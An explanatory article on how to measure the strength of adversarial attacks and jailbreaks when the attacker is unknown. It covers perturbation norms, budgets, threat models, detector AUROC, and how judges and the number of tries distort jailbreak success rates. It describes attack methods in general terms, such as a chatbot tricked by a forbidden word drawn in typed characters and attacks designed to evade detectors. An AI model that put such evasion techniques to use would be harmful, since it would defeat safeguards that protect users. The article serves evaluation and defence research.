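# Measuring the strength of adversarial attacks when the attack behaviour is unknown

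## Adversarial inputs and the terms used to describe them

An adversarial input is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The alteration may be tiny, such as faint noise over a photograph or one wrong letter in a news story. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, reports in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers fooled spam filters this way in 2004, and that in 2013 two groups independently found an effective method that also worked on neural networks.

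Most research on adversarial attacks is done under laboratory conditions, where the person testing the model also chose the attack and so knows the original input, the altered input, the method and the limits. Someone who runs a model in public knows far less and has to estimate an attack's strength from indirect measures: the apparent size of the change to the input, its frequency content, how sharply the model's output changes, and how much a disturbance grows as it passes through the layers. The few terms needed to discuss these measures come mostly from work on image classifiers.

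### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers and picks one label from a fixed set. For a photograph, the numbers are brightness values, three per pixel (red, green, blue). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a network that first computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. The network predicts the class with the largest number.

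Suppose the classes are cat, dog and fox, and the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, their sum is about 11.2, and the outputs are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The prediction is "cat". People treat these outputs as probabilities, though predictions with an output of 0.66 are not guaranteed to be right 66% of the time.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs for which those classes tie for the highest score. An attacker who wants a wrong label has to move the input across such a boundary, usually while keeping its original class recognisable to a human.

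### An image, a sentence and a jailbreak

The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every number in the image by at most 0.007, which matches the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and the image classifier GoogLeNet changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

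To explain why such small changes can alter a model's output, Goodfellow and colleagues started with a linear model, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If all n inputs move by an amount ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, the sum rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and every weight at plus or minus 0.01, the sum rises by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the sum by only about 0.03, because the positive and negative changes mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

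Attacks on text work differently because a letter can't be changed by an amount as small as 0.007. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that sorts news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. One item described the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, which the town marked "in a mood of optimism". The classifier labelled the item World with 57% confidence. Changing the last letter of "mood" to P made it label the item Science/Technology with 95% confidence. Such edits barely affected human readers' accuracy at the same task, with a median of 87.5% on clean items and 85.7% on attacked ones.

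For chatbots, forbidden output is a bigger concern than wrong labels. A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model produce something its developer has tried to prevent. NIST describes a chatbot that withheld harmful information when a forbidden word appeared in plain English but supplied the information when the same word was drawn with typed characters.

### Perturbation, norms and budget

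The clean original, x, is the input before the attack, and x′ is the attacked input. The perturbation is the difference between them, δ = x′ − x. If a four-pixel grey image is (0.5, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4) before the attack and (0.6, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) after it, the perturbation is (0.1, 0, −0.3, 0).

A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a perturbation. Four norms are common in this literature, and they can give four different lengths for the same vector.

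| Norm | What it measures | For (0.1, 0, −0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed entries | 2 |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.01 + 0.09) ≈ 0.316 |
| L∞ (L-infinity) | largest single change | 0.3 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 unchanged. Differing conventions can also make published numbers incomparable. Some papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so an L∞ of 16 on the second scale is about 0.063 on the first. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a changed pixel once, however many of its three colour values differ, whereas an earlier few-pixel attack counted each colour value separately.

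None of the norms matches how visible a perturbation is to people. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019) shows two attacked photographs whose perturbations both have an L∞ of 16 out of 255. The perturbation on a picture of the Alps is plain to see, while the one on a picture of a koala is invisible even though its L2 is larger.

The budget is the limit that a study places on the attacker. It is needed because an attacker with no limit could swap the panda for a photograph of a gibbon. The budget is usually a maximum on the norm of the perturbation, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. *Gradient Similarity* (2018), a paper on detecting attacks, allows the L1, L2 or L∞ norm. For text, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to up to 10% of the characters in a document. An attacker may stay well below the budget, and theirs needed to change only 4.18% of the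 characters on average to get a wrong label at a confidence of 0.5.

A budget can also cap computation or the number of queries, which are inputs the attacker sends to the model to see its output. The number of queries is an imperfect measure of effort. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examines a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last of the leading teams to submit, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Some authors use "strength" to mean the norm limit, but *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification* (2023) uses it for the number of queries.

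### The main families of attack

Attackers in the research literature either fix the budget and look for the most damaging perturbation within it, or fix the goal and look for the smallest perturbation that achieves it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) belongs to the first kind. It uses the gradient, which lists how fast the model's error changes as each input number changes, and takes only a single step in order to be fast. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient at each one, which usually finds a more damaging perturbation within the same budget.

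DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack are of the second kind. DeepFool searches for the smallest L2 change that produces any wrong class. Carlini-Wagner searches for the smallest change, in L0, L2 or L∞, that produces a class the attacker chooses, and has a setting that requires the model to misclassify with high confidence rather than by a narrow margin. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes as few pixels as possible, however much each has to change. Query-only attacks use the model's outputs, either the scores or just the final label, instead of its gradient. NIST reports that recent ones typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

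An attack with a fixed perturbation budget tends to use most of it, even when a much smaller perturbation would have changed the model's prediction. An attack that minimises perturbation size stops just past the decision boundary, unless its confidence setting requires it to go further. The size of a perturbation can therefore reflect either the attacker's budget or the image's distance from the boundary, depending on the method.

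### What the attacker wants and knows

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that every study state a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker only wants a malicious program to be labelled "benign", and can make large changes to the program as long as it still does its damage.

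White-box access means the attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. Gray-box access is anything in between, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds "no-box" for an attacker with no direct access at all. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found some papers in which the "white-box" attacker has the training data, others in which that attacker does not, and one in which the "black-box" attacker owned ready-made models for the same task. Owning such models helps an attacker because perturbations often transfer, so one prepared on a substitute model can be used on the target.

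An attacker can also know the model without knowing its defences. The "zero-knowledge" adversary in *Gradient Similarity* has the network's parameters but does not know that anyone is checking the inputs. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to such an attacker as a bare minimum that proves little about resistance to other attacks.

### Success rates, detectors and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs in a stated set on which the attacker reaches the goal. The goal must also be stated, because the rate depends on it. Cornelius and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on SHIELD, a defence that relies on image compression, and tried to make the model output the label it had rated least likely. They succeeded on 643 images, or 64.3%. The model mislabelled 983 images, so the success rate would have been 98.3% if the goal had been any wrong label.

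A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags any input that scores above a threshold. A false alarm is a clean input that the detector flags. Suppose three attacked inputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.45, the detector catches two of the three attacks and raises one false alarm.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The six inputs above form nine attacked-clean pairs, and the attacked input scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A detector that guesses at random would be expected to score 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

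A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless if attacks are rare, because most of its alarms may be false. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 90 of them and flags 1% of the clean inputs raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. Detectors also tend to fit the attacks that their builders had at hand. Serban, Poll and Visser (2020) note in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* that different attacks sometimes produce different perturbations, and that a detector may then need retraining.

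### What an operator has to work with

The operator of a deployed model sees the inputs but doesn't know which, if any, have been altered. Only the attacker knows the clean original, the perturbation, the method and the budget. A jailbreak written from scratch may have no clean original, in which case the perturbation is undefined. An operator who hosts the model does, however, have full access to its scores, gradients and internal layers.

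*Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (Nicholson and Emanuele, 2023) shows how much harder it is to identify an attack without the true perturbation. The researchers built 17 classes of attacked images from five attacks, four of them at four budgets each, and trained a network to name the class. The network was right 99.4% of the time when given the true perturbation, and about 85% of the time when given an estimate, which the researchers made by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the result from the attacked image. That is still far above the 6% expected from guessing, but the network had trained on all 17 classes and has no label for any other attack. Every attack in the data had also succeeded, and the target model had no defences.

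A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues the web pages that its phishing detector had been unsure about in July 2022. They counted some 9,000 pages, though NIST's summary gives 4,600. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. According to NIST, the researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of optimisation. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, also turned up no attack that used gradients. The researchers did not conclude that such attacks never happen. They answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)" and called for work on the forensics of adversarial examples.

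## What the strength of an attack can mean when the attacker is unknown

Researchers use the "strength" of an attack to mean at least five different quantities, and a change that raises one can lower another. *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019), a paper on detecting attacked images, uses the word for the perturbation budget ε, for the success rate, and for the success rate that remains after deleting random parts of the perturbation.

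| Meaning of "strength" | What it describes | What someone has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Size | the length of one perturbation | the clean original and the attacked input |
| Effect | the change that one perturbation causes in one model's output | the same pair, and the model |
| Capability | how well an attack method does over many inputs and budgets | the attack procedure, run on known inputs and models |
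| Vulnerability | how small a perturbation can be and still change the model's answer | the model and a sample of clean inputs |
| Detectability | how well a stated detector separates attacked inputs from clean ones | the detector's scores on inputs known to be attacked or clean |

A single attacked input is not enough to measure any of these. A detector can give the input a suspicion score, but an operator can't interpret that score without testing the detector on labelled examples. An operator who also has the model and some clean inputs can measure the model's vulnerability, and can measure the capability of published attacks by running them. These measurements show what an attacker could do, but they don't establish what was done to the input in question.

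### How the five quantities come apart

Strength most often means size, and Cornelius and colleagues use it this way. A larger attack does not necessarily have a larger effect. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-imaging models, the budget rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, while the white-box success rate on convolutional networks stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. That rate had little room to rise, but the black-box rate had plenty and also stayed nearly flat, between 75.5% and 79.0%.

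In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) define the strength of a jailbreak prompt by its effect on a language model. They sample ten responses to the prompt and have a second model score each from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). The mean of the ten scores is the prompt's strength, and the maximum is its success. A prompt that gets one fully harmful answer and nine refusals would have a strength of 0.1 and a success of 1. Both numbers depend on the model as well as the prompt, and the scoring requires the original harmful request, before the attacker disguised it.

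The capability of an attack method is harder to measure, because a success rate at one budget may not hold at another. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe a benchmark that gives every attack the same number of queries and plots the model's accuracy against the perturbation size. The lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each size forms a reference curve, and an attack scores 1 if its curve matches the reference. The benchmark covered 102 attacks and nine networks. APGD, a variant of PGD and one of the best attacks, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another on the same set of images, so an attack's capability also depends on its implementation. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, found that the success rates of jailbreaks also vary substantially with settings such as the prompt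 template and the number of conversation rounds, so they want researchers to report the spread over many settings.

A model's vulnerability does not depend on who attacks it, or on whether anyone does. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness as the L2 length of the smallest perturbation that changes its label, averaged over the data. A model with a low average is vulnerable.

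Larger perturbations are often easier to detect. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people mostly missed small perturbations but spotted more than 80% of those at 8/255. Automatic detectors follow this pattern less consistently. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), one of two detection statistics generally improves as the budget grows, while the other often gets worse. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026), attacks on a model that locates objects in pictures had already reduced its performance to nearly zero at a budget of 4. Beyond that budget, attacks that make objects vanish became slightly harder to detect, because the model became more confident in predicting background.

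Two attacks with similar effects can also differ widely in how easy they are to detect. Roth and colleagues' standard attack cut one network's accuracy to 2.6%, and their detector caught 99.1% of the attacked images. When they designed the attack to evade the detector, the undefended network's accuracy was similar, at 2.8%, but the detector caught only 71.4% of the attacked images and raised more false alarms.

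Claims that a detector catches every small perturbation deserve some suspicion. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a detector robust to perturbations up to size ε could be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. The classifier would search within ε/2 of its input for a point that the detector accepts, and return that point's label. The clean original also lies within ε/2 of the input, so the accepted point is at most ε from the original, close enough for the detector's robustness to guarantee the correct label. The search would take far too long in practice, but the published results for 12 of the 14 detectors Tramèr checked implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known.

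### Two changes of equal size on two linear models

A model with two inputs, a and b, shows why none of these quantities depends on the perturbation alone. The model computes the score 3a + 4b and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. The clean input (0.252, 0.036) scores 0.9 on this model and also on a second model, which computes the score 4a − 3b.

| Change to the input | L2 length | Score, weights (3, 4) | Score, weights (4, −3) |
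|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| (−0.16, 0.12) | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

On the first model, the change (−0.12, −0.16) lowers the score by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and flips the answer. The change (−0.16, 0.12) lowers the score by 0.48 through a and raises it by 0.48 through b, so the score stays the same. On the second model, the effects of the two changes are reversed. Both changes are the same size under every norm from the previous section, with an L0 of 2, an L1 of 0.28, an L2 of 0.2 and an L∞ of 0.16.

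The argument that strength is a relation between a perturbation, a model, a goal and a budget rests on four premises:

1. Perturbations of the same size can have different effects on the same model.
2. The same perturbation can have different effects on different models.
3. Whether an effect counts as a success depends on the attacker's goal.
4. Whether the attacker can use a perturbation at all depends on the budget.

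The table establishes premises 1 and 2 for linear models, and both also hold for large networks. On direction, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the label, where d is the number of input values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The proof assumes the decision boundary is flat or only slightly curved, and their experiments with deep networks closely matched the result. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions can still change the label with a perturbation only about ten times as long as the minimum.

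An attack's success rate can depend on the model it is tested against. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) reports that LGV, one of the strongest attacks that transfer from a substitute model, succeeded 87.39% of the time against a standard model but 2.17% of the time against a model trained on attacked images.

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. The change (−0.12, −0.16) lowers the first model's score to −0.1, which is enough for an attacker who wants any negative score but not for one who wants a confident "no" at −0.5 or below. Success also depends on the budget. An attacker limited to an L2 length of 0.15 can't flip the first model's answer, because the shortest change that brings its score to zero has length 0.9/5 = 0.18. The choice of norm matters too. An L∞ limit of 0.13 rules out (−0.12, −0.16) but allows (−0.13, −0.13), which lowers the score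 to −0.01 and also flips the answer.

If the premises hold, a number for an attack's strength means little unless it is reported with the model, the goal, the budget and the clean input. The clean input matters because, if it had scored 1.2, the same change would have left the score at 0.2 and the answer at "yes".

Researchers can average a perturbation's effect over many models and treat the average as the perturbation's own strength, but the average depends on which models are included. Such averages are still useful among similar models. Angell and colleagues tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models and found that a prompt's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented ordinary prompts in similar ways.

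### One attacked input, many possible originals

An operator of the first model receives the input (0.132, −0.124), which scores −0.1. It could have come from any of these originals:

| Possible original | Perturbation | Size (L2) | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.252, 0.036) | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0.2 | −1 |
| (0.292, −0.244) | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0.2 | 0 |
| (0.132, −0.124) | none | 0 | 0 |

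Every point x in the input space is a possible original, with the perturbation x′ − x. Full knowledge of the model doesn't rule out any of these candidates, because they all give the same attacked input x′ and so the same output, gradient and internal activity. The size and effect of the attack therefore can't be determined from the attacked input without further assumptions.

Assuming a budget helps somewhat. If the operator assumes that no attacker moves an input by more than 0.2 in L2, the score can have changed by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the original scored between −1.1 and 0.9. This bounds the original score but doesn't estimate it, and it doesn't rule out that there was no attack.

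Discrete inputs have the same problem. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes each program in a malware data set by 76 features that are either present or absent. Attacks that altered up to four features cut a classifier's accuracy from 69% to 42%. If an attacker may switch any four or fewer features, an observed program could have come from any of 1,356,202 originals.

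Even with the clean originals, an operator cannot work out everything about the attacker. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) describes an attacker by what it believes about the model, which perturbations it can make, and what it wants. The paper proves that for a linear model and any observed perturbation, one can fix any two of these and find a third that makes the perturbation optimal. For example, the change (−0.12, −0.16) is the best choice for an attacker who knows the weights (3, 4) and has an L2 limit of 0.2. It is also the best choice for one who wrongly believes that the weights are equal but finds a harder to change than b, with a limit on a²/3 + b²/4.

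Choi and colleagues inferred attackers that reproduced the observed perturbations perfectly on two real data sets, although the inferred parameters were further from the truth than the starting guess. Recovery improved with polynomial models, because their gradient differs from input to input and so each attack adds information. With these models, the method recovered the attacker's goal and abilities almost exactly on synthetic data, but the attacker's beliefs only partly, and increasing the number of observed attacks from 100 to 5,000 hardly helped. Defences built on the inferred attackers still achieved roughly 90–100% of the improvement that knowing the true attacker would have given. The method needs pairs of clean and attacked inputs and the general form of the attacker's problem, which an operator may not have.

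### Whether a good model of clean data would solve the problem

One objection is that someone with a good model of real photographs could find the true original by discarding the implausible candidates. Nearly all the images close to a photograph of a panda, for example, are slightly noisy versions of it that no camera would produce.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold, the thin region of input space that realistic inputs occupy. Roth and colleagues found that attacked images on a standard data set were much closer to their own originals than to any other image in the set. For one common attack, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image. The original would therefore be easy to find if it were in the operator's files, but new photographs usually aren't,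 so the operator has to choose among all the photographs that someone could have taken.

A more basic difficulty is that clean data are only half of what the calculation needs. Gallego and colleagues want the probability of each original x given the observed input x′. By Bayes' rule,

p(x | x′) ∝ p(x′ | x) · p(x).

Clean data can be used to estimate p(x), the probability of each original x, but not p(x′ | x), the probability that an attacker would turn x into x′.

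Suppose that for every 1,000 genuine inputs at (0.132, −0.124) there are 10,000 at (0.252, 0.036), and that these are the only two candidates for the original input. If attackers move one in 1,000 of the more common inputs to the less common point, the operator sees ten attacked inputs there alongside 1,000 genuine ones, so about 99% are clean. If attackers move half of them, the operator sees 5,000 attacked inputs alongside the same 1,000, so about 83% are attacked. The most probable perturbation size is therefore 0 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, even though the clean-data model is perfect in both.

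Gallego and colleagues simulate the unknown attacker. They draw an input from the clean-data model, draw a plausible set of aims and beliefs for the attacker, compute the attack that would follow, and keep the input only if the result is close to the observed input. The inputs they keep are a sample of likely originals. An operator could use this sample to estimate the size and effect of the perturbation, but the estimates would depend on the assumptions about the attacker.

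Some attacked inputs would also fit any model of clean data. The study that found ordinary adversarial examples off the manifold also found others on it. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and Shu (2018) generated images from scratch, searching for ones that were likely under a generative model, recognisable to people and misclassified by the target. These images have no clean original, so they have no perturbation size, even though they affect the model.

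Generative models can also fail to recover the original image even when one exists. Some defences "purify" an attacked image by passing it through a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) measured the L2 distance to the clean original before and after this step. In one typical setting, the distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, although the purified images as a group resembled clean images more closely than the attacked images had.

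### Two definitions that point in opposite directions

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, call an adversarial example stronger when it lies closer to the original, since a tiny change that fools a model is more impressive than a large one. Their formal measure applies to a linear classifier and a class of inputs. Let i be the average input of that class, j the average input of the other class, and m the mirror image of i on the far side of the decision boundary. The strength is

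s = arctan( ‖j − m‖ / ‖i − m‖ ),

which runs from 0° to 90°. If the mirror image of one class average is the other class average, crossing the boundary means turning into a typical member of the other class, and the strength is 0°. As the boundary moves closer to i, the distance ‖i − m‖ shrinks and the strength approaches 90°.

Suppose the class averages are (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). For a model with weights (3, 4), the mirror image of (0.5, 0) is (0.14, −0.48), which is 0.6 from its own class average and 0.8 from the other, so the strength is arctan(0.8/0.6), or about 53°. For weights (4, −3), the two distances swap and the strength is about 37°. The strength equals the angle between the model's weights and the line joining the averages when the boundary passes midway between the averages, as it does here.

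If b were zero for every real input, these two models would classify every real input identically, but one would still have stronger adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. In one of their calculations, the data vary a million times less in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction then changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs. A model can therefore be accurate on clean data and still be very vulnerable to adversarial examples.

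Roth and colleagues instead measure the "effective Bernoulli-q strength" of a set of existing perturbations. They keep each entry of a perturbation with probability q, set it to zero otherwise, and count how often the attack still succeeds. With q = 1 this is the ordinary success rate. On the first linear model, (−0.12, −0.16) succeeds only if both entries are kept, because the a entry alone leaves the score at 0.54 and the b entry alone leaves it at 0.26. Its strength at q = 0.5 is therefore 0.25. Doubling the perturbation to (−0.24, −0.32) makes the b entry sufficient on its own, which raises the strength to 0.5.

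Roth and colleagues treat the longer perturbation as stronger, while Tanay and Griffin would find it less impressive. The two views conflict most over attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation. These attacks often fail when the perturbation loses a few entries, so their effective strength falls quickly as q drops below 1.

The definitions disagree because Tanay and Griffin's formula describes the vulnerability of a model, while Roth and colleagues' formula describes the effect of given perturbations. The first can be computed from the boundary and the class averages, without an attack. The second requires the model and pairs of clean and attacked inputs. If the boundary moves closer to the data and the perturbation stays the same, the attack generally becomes stronger by both definitions. Pushing inputs further past the boundary without moving the boundary increases only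 the effective strength.

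## Attack success as the outcome a measure must predict

Anyone who estimates an attack's strength from indirect measures has to compare the estimate with what attacks achieve, usually expressed as the attack success rate. Measured success rates can themselves be off by tens of percentage points, so when a candidate measure disagrees with a success rate, the error may be in the success rate.

### What a success rate estimates

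*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack's success rate with the result of a drug trial. Doctors care about the survival rate in a trial because it is evidence about future patients. Likewise, a researcher who reports that a jailbreak worked on 65% of test requests is making a claim about requests outside the test, and must say which ones. The paper's framework traces the steps from a vague goal to a percentage. The examples below describe an imaginary test.

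| Step | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | the question behind the test | Does this chatbot help fraudsters? |
| Threat model | what counts as success, which requests matter, and what the attacker may do | a usable scam email; requests that fraudsters would make; 20 tries, prompts only |
| Success probability | the quantity to estimate | the chance that such a request succeeds within 20 tries |
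| Protocol | the test that someone actually runs | 100 written requests, 20 responses to each |
| Judge | how each response gets its label | a second language model answers "harmful" or "harmless" |

They argue that two success rates are comparable if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each test measures its probability accurately. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail the first condition, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

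Poorly chosen requests can break the second condition. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study, which had reported success rates of 31% to 52% on them with no attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, only one clearly did. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

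### The number of tries

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Many jailbreak studies allow several tries and count a request as a success if any try works. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

Suppose each try of an attack has a 50% chance of success on two requests, a 5% chance on four others, and no chance on a further four. With one try per request, the expected success rate is (2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.05)/10 = 12%. With 20 tries per request, the same attack on the same model almost certainly succeeds on the first two requests and has a 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% chance on each of the next four, so the expected rate rises to 46%.

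The next example replaces the perfect judge with one that recognises 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, with each mistake independent of the others.

| Tries per request | Perfect judge | Judge with errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 15% |
| 20 | 46% | 80% |

When the attack gets 20 tries at each request, the judge has 20 chances to make a mistake. It wrongly counts the attack as successful on about 64% of the requests where the attack never works.

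Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula has to be applied to each request separately, because applying it to the average chance gives a different answer. Here, the average chance of 12% would give 92% for 20 tries instead of 46%.

Published comparisons have given attacks different numbers of tries. One study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new method's result was based on a response picked from 392 per request, while the older method's was based on a single response. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time. They also sent the 160 requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 chatbot 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and their judge counted at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks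 in the earlier study had reached 88% on that chatbot, with a slightly different judge.

More randomness did not make the average response much more harmful. In a related experiment, the success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with randomness. At high settings, many requests that had almost never worked had a small chance of working on each try, and therefore a large chance of working at least once in 49 tries.

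The number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On the chatbot Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that one attack beat another by 64% to 32%. After they changed the number and arrangement of the tries, the first attack lost by 16% to 66%. They did not repeat the runs, so part of the change may be due to chance. They recommend plotting success against the number of tries. Running hundreds of tries per request takes a lot of computation, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a few tries per request to estimate the success rate for many more.

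### The judge's errors

The judge can be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and some judges give graded scores instead of a yes or no. Let α be the true success probability of a single response. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

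TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate, α, is 0.5 for two models and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first model's responses, so the expected measured success rate is 46%. On the second model's responses, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, so the expected measured rate is 60%. The models are equally safe, and the 14-point difference comes entirely from the judge's errors.

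Differences between real judges can be far larger. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests. One family of attacks scored 96.0% when any response without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when the language model Qwen3 judged the responses by written criteria. It ranked highest of the eight by the first method and lowest by the second. When the researchers read 50 of the responses, they found that 31 only restated the request in English, so 96.0% is clearly too high. But nobody had checked Qwen3 against human labels for this task, so 2.7% may be wrong too.

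*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The test was harder than ordinary use because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals. The paper proposes multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. If a judge flags the responses to 60% of requests and half of those responses are harmful, the corrected rate is 30%. The corrected rate still leaves out successful attacks that the judge missed.

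A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked for ten verdicts instead of one and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they turned off the judge's randomness, the fall disappeared. The order of the attacks stayed the same throughout, so a ranking may be reliable even when this kind of noise changes the percentages.

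However, unanimity is a strict rule, because a response that the judge correctly calls harmful 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of ten such verdicts in a row. A judge without randomness can also make the same mistake every time, so its verdicts can be unanimous and wrong.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), published in October by an industry and academic consortium, tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first as written and then as altered by 11 known attacks. The share of responses judged unsafe rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The researchers call this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. Three models had a negative gap, meaning that fewer of their responses were judged unsafe under attack. The researchers could not tell whether those models had recognised the attacks, had failed to understand the altered requests,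 or had given answers that the judge misread.

The benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones when the researchers checked it against human labels. They therefore warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise. By the formula above, a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, but this one flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. At least one of the error rates must have been very different on the benchmark's own responses.

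Subtracting the baseline removes the judge's errors only if they are equally common with and without the attack. The researchers say responses to attacks are harder to judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary responses and 12% of attacked ones, a perfectly safe model would show a 7-point gap.

### One budget, a median or a whole curve

For image classifiers, judging whether an attack succeeded is rarely difficult, because the test images have known labels, and the choice of budget matters more. Cinà and colleagues define the success rate at a budget ε as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies after a perturbation no larger than ε. Other studies report the median perturbation size that an attack needs. The benchmark by Cinà and colleagues instead uses the whole robustness curve, which plots accuracy against perturbation size. A smaller area under the curve means a more effective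 attack.

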